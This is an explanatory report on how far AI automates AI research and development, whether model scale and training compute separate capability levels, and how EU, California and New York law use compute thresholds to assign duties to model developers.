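Usage data show how people and AI divide work in practice. Anthropic distinguishes between automated use of Claude, in which people hand over a task, and augmented use, in which they work on it with the model. Automated use on Claude.ai had overtaken augmented use in an earlier report, but by November 2025 augmented use was again more common. The balance can shift when people bring different tasks to the product, even if the product hasn't changed, so usage data are better for studying habits than for assigning an agent an autonomy level.

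In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of the company's research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well people and software oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic created a prototype called the R&D Automation Index to measure how much of the work AI does.

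The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks at AI companies, such as watching a training run for problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far it thought current AI automated the work. Anthropic calls the grades AL0 to AL5:

| Grade | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0. Not used | Nothing | Everything |
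| AL1. Marginal | Occasionally helps with lookups, ideas or polishing text | Work much as before |
| AL2. Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly lead the work, and review everything |
| AL3. Collaborates | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and join the parts together |
| AL4. Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct its course and approve the results |
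| AL5. Autonomous | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

These grades don't match the levels of Feng and colleagues. A person who corrects an AI's course and approves its results at AL4 acts as both a Level 3 consultant and a Level 4 approver.

Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes Claude as collaborating on about 90 per cent of the work. That figure includes the 26 per cent Claude led, so roughly 64 per cent or slightly more was at AL3.

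### How far to trust the 26 per cent

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. The models might overestimate how much Claude contributed. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. Human ratings on this scale also involve a lot of judgement, and Epoch AI calls its own "quite subjective".

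A constant bias would probably not explain such a large rise, because it would affect the February figure too. A change in the rating model or the records could more easily explain it. If agents wrote many more messages in August than in February, for example, the raters would have seen more evidence of AI's work even if the division of work had stayed the same. Staff could check for this by rating a random sample from both months without seeing the models' ratings.

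AI's share can also rise without people handing over anything they used to do. Suppose an index counts pieces of work, and in February people lead 99 out of 100 and AI leads one. By August people still lead the same 99, but AI leads 34 because extra experiments have become cheap to run. AI's share has risen from 1 per cent to 34/133, or about 26 per cent. For readers to tell whether AI had replaced people's work or added to it, Anthropic would need to publish the amount of work at each grade as well as the shares.

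A share of work doesn't measure speed either. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, addresses speed directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If the central estimate is right, much of the gain probably came from work that Claude didn't lead, or from causes other than AI.

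Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing this evidence could help other companies speed up. He also cited METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which is consistent with there being no work at AL5.

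### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI chose a milestone rather than a percentage. In October 2025 it announced that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Ghaffary reports that in early September 2026 the company published an update on its work towards automating research.

The word "intern" implies both a level of capability and a level of autonomy. An intern usually can't do everything an experienced researcher can, and also works under direction. Anyone checking whether a system has reached the milestone would need to know how hard its tasks are, how much direction people give it, and how well they have defined the tasks. Task definition matters because turning a vague idea into a clear assignment may be the hardest part of research.

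Suppose a research intern of this kind completes most of its tasks, but half of those completed tasks require human intervention. In an assisted evaluation, that half wouldn't count as successes in the first round, when the agent has no help. The system could be at Level 2, 3 or 4 in the scheme of Feng and colleagues, depending on whether people took over the work, gave advice or only approved actions the agent proposed.

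## Whether model size and training compute separate the levels

Developers decide whether a driving feature is Level 2 or Level 3, and whether an agent asks for approval, when they design the product. A larger model can't change either by itself, so the dispute over scale is mostly about levels of performance and generality.

The claim that scale separates these levels can mean that bigger models tend to be at higher levels (correlation), that no model below a certain size can reach a given level (necessity), or that any model above a certain size will reach it (sufficiency). Evidence of correlation is much easier to find than evidence of necessity or sufficiency.

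### What scaling laws predict

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured how well each predicted text. They used loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 per cent.

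When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, loss fell along a smooth curve as the number of parameters *N* grew:

L(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076

Here *N*c is a constant that depends on the data. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. A model with a loss of 2 would drop to 1.9, and the typical probability it assigns to the right token would rise from 13.5 to 15 per cent. For training compute the exponent is only 0.050, so halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

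The shape of the model hardly affected its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) corrected the advice developers had drawn from these curves. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They thought the earlier study went wrong partly because it used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than necessary.

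They then tested their advice by training Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. This was over 7 points more than Gopher, a larger model trained with the same amount of compute. Parameter counts therefore don't reliably rank models by performance, and training compute couldn't have separated these two.

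The scaling laws are also only fits to data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats them as local models because the slope can differ from one range of sizes to another. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually.

The main limitation of scaling laws for defining levels is that they predict only loss. A developer can't use the formula to work out whether a model with a loss of 1.9 will match the median tax adviser.

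### Sutton and Gwern on general methods and compute

The broader case for scale comes from the history of AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that can use a lot of computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Chess researchers spent years writing their understanding of the game into programs, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed rules for finding edges.

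Sutton's examples support a long-run correlation between computation and ability, but they don't show that computation is sufficient. He argues that methods built on human knowledge make poor use of extra computation, so a developer also needs a method that can use it well. Sutton names two, learning and search. A chess program searches during the game, so his lesson applies to inference compute as well as training compute.

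In 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3, Gwern made a bolder claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that simple learning methods will produce general intelligence if they have enough varied data and a large enough network. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 but otherwise similar, and its design was already two years old. Yet it could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. Gwern took this as evidence for the scaling hypothesis.

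He also suggested how new abilities could arrive suddenly without a change in the training method. A small network trained on a few thousand sums can do well by memorising them. A dataset as large as the internet contains too many sums to memorise, so a network that has learned a procedure for addition will predict the text better. With enough data and training, the procedure would replace memorisation.

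Two years later Gwern judged that the hypothesis had held up. But when he wrote the original essay, he had no way to predict which abilities would appear at which loss, and anyone who wanted to use scale as a boundary would have to know that.

### Abilities that appear in larger models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases like Gwern's. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, performance stays close to guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rises well above it. These are some of their cases, with the scale at which performance first rose:

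| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with short numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Arithmetic with short numbers | LaMDA | 68 billion | about 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 of the subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

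This is good evidence that larger models do better within each family, but not that any particular size is necessary. LaMDA needed about five times as many parameters as GPT-3 and over four times the compute to do the same arithmetic. Wei and colleagues also list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than guessing, while LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. PaLM's training data contained more computer code and more languages than LaMDA's, and its design differed in some details, such as how it split up numbers. Nobody has retrained the models changing one thing at a time to see which differences mattered, because that would cost too much.

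These studies also use a threshold far below the boundaries in most level schemes. They count an ability as emergent once a model does clearly better than guessing, while Morris and colleagues' Level 2 requires a model to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults. Wei and colleagues warn that an ability may appear and then stop improving before it is good enough for its purpose.

### When the scoring creates the jump

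In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to how researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and only a completely correct answer counts. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right | Whole answers right |
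|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 10 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 of 10 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 of 10 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 of 10 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 of 10 | 90% |

When accuracy per step rises 15 points, from 80 to 95 per cent, the share of fully correct answers rises 49 points. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned to solve these problems.

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. When the model gets each step right 50 per cent of the time, it solves one problem in a thousand. On a test of 100 problems, it will score zero about nine times out of ten and appear to have no ability.

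Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model ranks the right option highest and no marks otherwise. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image models by choosing a strict enough score.

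Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near zero. They doubted that this fully explained the jumps, since many were on multiple-choice tests with no intermediate steps. But multiple-choice scoring can also cause jumps. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 32 to 34 per cent while the most likely wrong option stays at 33, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1.

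*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) reports that eight of nine language models solved none of six problems of a certain type, while the ninth solved all six. The paper attributes this to the scoring, because an answer needs two correct parts to count. That alone seems too weak an explanation. A model that got each part right 70 per cent of the time would solve about half of the problems, so requiring both parts makes scores rise only slightly more sharply as models improve. Six problems are also too few to show how large the gap between the models was.

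Strict scoring is sometimes appropriate. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in a ten-digit account number goes to the wrong account, so the person making it has good reason to count only perfect answers. A level boundary is also an all-or-nothing score, and a system may cross it suddenly even if its underlying ability grows slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is most useful for forecasting, because an evaluator who tracks accuracy per step will notice a system approaching a boundary, which an evaluator who tracks only whole answers may miss.

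### Jumps that remain under other measures

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that real jumps might exist, and several later studies have looked for them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. This pattern held regardless of model size or the number of training tokens, and also when the scoring was continuous.

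If this is right, size matters mainly as a way to lower the loss. A small model that trains for longer can reach the same loss as a large one, and would gain the ability at the same loss threshold. The ability may then require reaching that threshold, but it would not require a particular number of parameters.

Loss would still be an awkward way to separate levels. It depends on how a developer splits text into tokens and which text it tests on, so figures from different developers are hard to compare. The threshold also has to be found separately for each task.

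Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that chance also affects whether a model learns a task. They studied small Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ten models at each size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models learned it while others of the same size never did, but all ten models learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

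Strict scoring doesn't explain the jumps in this study, because they also appear in a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the right answer. That probability stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier words to use. When they transferred the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy saved just after the jump to the one saved just before it, the earlier copy gained most of the new ability.

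Size affected how likely these models were to have the ability, but a given size neither guaranteed it nor was strictly necessary for it. The largest model has less than one per cent of GPT-3's parameters, so luck may play a different role in the models people use. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in small models, on several continuous measures at once.

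The clearest case that scale is necessary for an ability concerns depth, the number of layers in a model. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a problem in which a model has to look something up, use the result to look up something else, and so on. At a given difficulty, a model with too few layers can't solve it under any scoring method. This is a minimum number of layers, though, not a minimum number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found that depth barely affected loss, but loss is an average and can hide an ability, so a test that depends on several lookups in a row might separate two models with almost the same loss.

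### Reasoning, tools and post-training

The limit on depth applies to a single pass through the model, which produces one token. A model that writes down an intermediate result can read it back on the next pass and continue from there, so it can carry out more steps than it has layers. This is one reason why reasoning models can do more with the same parameters.

A model can also get more answers right by checking its work. Suppose it gets each of ten steps right 80 per cent of the time, then rereads its work and corrects half of its mistakes. Its accuracy per step rises to 90 per cent, and the share of answers with all ten steps right rises from 11 to 35 per cent. Checking uses more inference compute, but the model stays the same size.

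In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that asking a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Smaller models also wrote out steps, but doing so didn't improve their results. OpenAI went beyond prompting with o1, released in 2024, by training it to reason using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens what led to the successful ones. OpenAI reported that o1 improved both with more of this training and with more time to reason before answering. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the models that followed as combining the same kind of training with search while they answer. Sutton recommended both learning and search, so these models support his argument but weaken the case for size alone.

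Other kinds of post-training can make up for a large difference in size. OpenAI used people's ratings of answers to train its InstructGPT models to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues note that a version with 1.3 billion parameters did better than much larger models in human evaluations. Early research had suggested that training on written instructions worked only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another group soon made it work at 11 billion with a different design, so the apparent minimum size was a limit of the earlier method.

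Tools can have a similar effect. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can use a calculator, and a small model will then do as well as a large one if it recognises when to use it. Models can also look up documents instead of storing every fact in their parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues mention one such method that had roughly the effect of a tenfold increase in training data.

These cases show that performance can improve without a larger model, but a larger model with the same tools and post-training may well do even better.

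### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each of OpenAI's GPT models had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of initial training to keep up the pattern. It used much less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, from September 2025, estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training.

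GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 was consistent with the scaling laws. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much performance should rise with compute. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the initial training compute of GPT-4, and it improved by at least as much as the Llama trend predicted. This is some of the better evidence that scale causes improvement, because the eight Llama models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters but were released within eight months, so Meta's methods probably changed little between them. The comparison assumes that a trend among Meta's models also holds for OpenAI's.

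Other ways of improving models were cheaper than a very large training run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which Transformer describes as a smaller model. This is an outsider's guess about OpenAI's view. If it is correct, GPT-4.5's very large training run was not enough to match a smaller competitor on a task OpenAI cared about.

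Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 covers only the final training run. The total compute that went into developing GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A company may therefore need a great deal of compute to discover how to train a good small model, even if training that model takes little. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. It thought OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once the company had learned how to spend more on post-training productively.

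### Reaching the same performance with less

Better methods steadily lower the amount of training compute needed for a given result. Estimates of the gain run from about 3 times a year to about 60. Suppose reaching some level takes 10²⁵ FLOP today:

| Yearly gain | Needed after one year | Needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

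The last figure is hard to believe. It is about half the compute of a 40-million-parameter model in Wei and colleagues' list that could just about learn to add eight-digit numbers. The highest estimates probably describe a short period or a particular kind of task, and can't hold for years. But even if the compute needed falls by a factor of only 3 each year, it drops to a twenty-seventh in three years, so a fixed boundary in FLOP would miss more and more systems that reach the level with less compute. Laws that use compute limits have the same problem.

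Small models have benefited a great deal. Epoch AI found in the same 2025 review that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any size. The four measures it used included a set of difficult science questions, MMLU, and a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Even at half a byte per parameter, a card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 64 billion parameters. A model on such a card would have less than a quarter of Gopher's parameters, yet come close to the best systems of the previous year.

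This is strong evidence that last year's leading scores did not require models that large, although there are reasons to be cautious. Developers may have trained the small models on material resembling the tests. They may also have used text written by larger models, in which case someone had to build a large model first. Compressing a model to fit on a small card can also reduce its performance. The 2025 survey of emergent abilities reports that performance can collapse when developers store the parameters too coarsely, and that larger models tolerate more of this compression. Two copies of a model with the same parameter count and training can therefore perform at different levels if one is compressed more than the other.

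### LeCun, Marcus and Chollet

The best-known critics of scaling accept that larger models score better but deny that scale is enough for human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a system trained mainly to predict text doesn't learn how the physical world works, and that AI needs models that can predict the consequences of actions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data. He would combine them with software that handles explicit rules and symbols.

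François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objects to what most tests measure because he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how many it has. A model that passes a law exam after reading millions of pages of law has shown skill, but perhaps not much intelligence in this sense. His objection is partly about how levels are defined. The model would earn its level however much it had read if levels ranked performance, but if they ranked learning, it would need to master something unfamiliar from a few examples, as GPT-3 did to a limited extent.

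The strongest reply to all three is that people have mistaken a lack of scale for a fundamental limit before. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on the Word in Context test. Its developers suggested that its one-directional design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed building a large model that read text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design, but Wei and colleagues report that its performance on the test jumped between the 62-billion-parameter version and the 540-billion-parameter version, which used roughly nine times the compute.

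One such case is a reason to hesitate before calling a task impossible for larger models, but it can't show that larger models will overcome every remaining weakness. Wei and colleagues expected that some abilities might never appear, especially on tasks very different from anything in the training data.

The success of reasoning models has also made the dispute harder to settle, because both sides can cite it as evidence. Supporters of scaling can point out that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are ways to use more compute. Marcus can answer that a model which runs code and calls a calculator is already a neural network combined with symbolic software. To decide between them, a developer would have to enlarge a model while keeping its data, post-training, tools and inference compute the same, and test whether it gained the abilities that critics say are missing.

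## Using training compute as a legal threshold

Some laws divide AI models into two levels by training compute and place extra duties on developers of models above the threshold. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP in California and New York.

### Why lawmakers count FLOP

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. It has to reserve chips well in advance, so it knows roughly how large the training run will be.

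Compute is also a single number, and the European Commission points out that one threshold can therefore replace separate ones for parameters and training data. The Commission decided it couldn't precisely list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, because such models have too many uses.

A high threshold also spares most small developers. One of the Commission's worked examples uses a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, that run costs about $11 million and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about $110 million, both more than most university groups could afford.

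A fixed compute threshold covers more models as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Both counts grow faster each year, which could overstretch regulators and subject developers to rules that were never meant for them.

### The European Union's presumption

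The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Their developers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Commission presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

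EU law therefore uses capability as the criterion and compute as a proxy for it. *Recital 111* of the AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The criterion therefore rises as models improve, but the 10²⁵ threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the day amendments to the Act took effect. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models.

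A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run, so a company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have to give notice before training begins.

When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that its model is an exception. It must show, with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This is likely to be harder the further the model is above the threshold, because the Commission takes the excess into account. Safeguards don't help the argument, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk and not as proof that there is none. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties no longer apply, but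 the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Annex XIII

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. Two of them are the number of parameters and the amount of training compute. The others are:

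- the quality or size of the training data;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it;
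- the number of registered end users.

The last two could apply to a model of modest ability. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service, proposes a way to measure reach and gives biased models as an example of why reach matters. A biased model does more damage if millions of people use it, however capable it is.

Annex XIII doesn't assign weights to its criteria, so a developer below the threshold can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model, as it could if compute were the only criterion.

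### What counts as training compute

Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" amount of compute, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain what to add up. They aren't binding on developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

| Counts towards the total | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| All computation that directly updates the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Evaluating the model or searching it for weaknesses |
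| Generating private training data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a larger "parent" model for this one to imitate |
| | Research that helps only by teaching the developer's staff something |

Training a model to reason counts toward the threshold because the training updates its parameters. A developer that generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

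The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's life, so a model released below the compute threshold can cross it through later training.

Estimates need only be accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, so its model could be above the threshold even though the estimate complies with the guidelines.

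### Models that another company modifies

A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more compute on a larger model.

If the modifier doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. Oddly, a company can then have new duties only because it lacks that figure. Suppose it spends 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP modifying a model with systemic risk that took 2 × 10²⁵ to train. If it knows the original figure, the threshold is a third of that, or about 6.7 × 10²⁴, and it has no new duties. If it doesn't know and can't estimate the figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and it does have them.

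Very few modifications use a third as much compute as the original training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts typical fine-tuning at less than 1 per cent. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and says it is mainly meant for the future.

### Federal, California and New York thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because a much smaller model of that kind could help someone design a dangerous organism. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the federal reporting requirement.

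California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold to define a "frontier model", and counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of a frontier model must publish certain information when it releases one and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

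Under the revenue test, the same model can carry different duties depending on who develops it. If a start-up with revenue of $50 million and a company with revenue of $50 billion trained identical models using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, both would have a frontier model, but only the larger company would need the framework. The test spares small companies more directly than a compute threshold does, but a risky model may be subject to fewer duties because its developer does not yet have much revenue.

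New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 relied on how much developers spent on compute, but later amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the same $500 million revenue test. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's.

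The state laws use compute differently than the EU does. In California, a model trained on 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a frontier model by definition, even if its developer shows that it is weak. California's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from 2027 and can recommend changes to the legislature.

### Two models under the same rules

Suppose two companies, each with over $1 billion in revenue, sell their models in the EU, California and New York. The first model, Wren, took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Almost half of that was used for reasoning training, and Wren's test results are close to the best in the world. The second, Ox, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its test results are noticeably worse.

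| Rule | Wren | Ox |
|---|---|---|
| EU presumption, 10²⁵ FLOP | Not caught | Caught by its compute, but can be rebutted |
| EU designation, Annex XIII | Could be caught, most likely by its test results | Could be caught if it has many users |
| US executive order, 10²⁶ FLOP (revoked) | Not caught | Not caught |
| California and New York, 10²⁶ FLOP | Not caught | Not caught |

Ox's developer must notify the Commission even though its model is the weaker of the two. The developer's best argument is that Ox is well behind the most advanced models, and the results give that argument a reasonable chance of succeeding. Until the Commission accepts it, the developer has all the duties that apply to a model with systemic risk.

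Wren's developer doesn't have to notify anyone, because under the guidelines only compute currently triggers that duty. Wren may well have high-impact capabilities, which are the actual criterion in Article 51, but the Commission would have to notice Wren and designate it. In the United States, Wren would need about eleven times as much training compute to be covered, however good its results were.

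Wren is also close to the EU threshold. If its developer adds another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reasoning training, the total reaches 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the developer must notify the Commission. If a different company does the same training, it could produce the same model but would normally have no new duties, because the added training is only a sixth of Wren's original compute, which is below the one-third line.

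### Hooker's critique and Heim and Koessler's defence

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds would not achieve their purpose. She described the relationship between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), whereas a threshold fixed in law assumes that the relationship is stable. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her as arguing that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Hooker also objected that a developer can change a model's risk without any more training, by letting it reason for longer, sample many answers and pick the best, or look up documents.

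Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is imperfect but defend its use as a first filter to identify the models a regulator should examine more closely. They call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better "misguided", because capability tests supplement a compute threshold. A regulator can't test every model thoroughly, so it needs an easy way to choose which ones to test.

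*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute shouldn't determine whether a developer may go ahead with something dangerous, because compute is an imperfect guide to capability, which is itself an imperfect guide to risk. Compute can determine who has to evaluate their model, and the EU and the revoked American order mostly used it that way.

Much of Hooker's critique is compatible with this narrower role, but the filter can still catch a weak model or miss a strong one. Heim and Koessler's defence deals well with the first mistake, since a closer look at Ox would show that it is weak, though this would take some paperwork and testing. It deals less well with the second, because if the filter misses Wren, nobody takes the closer look that would reveal the mistake. The EU can correct this by designating the model. California and New York have no such power in their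 definitions, so they depend more on compute being a good proxy.

### Inference compute and distillation

Pistillo and Villalobos, cited by Ansari, identify four ways to build a highly capable model below a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, enlarge an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of compute on each answer. The last requires no extra training. Ansari illustrates this loophole with hypothetical figures, suggesting that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ with enough inference compute.

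The gains from inference compute are limited. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes inference compute as a serious threat to training thresholds, but notes that most of a 100,000-fold increase might be wasted on a model at the level of GPT-4 until researchers found ways to use it.

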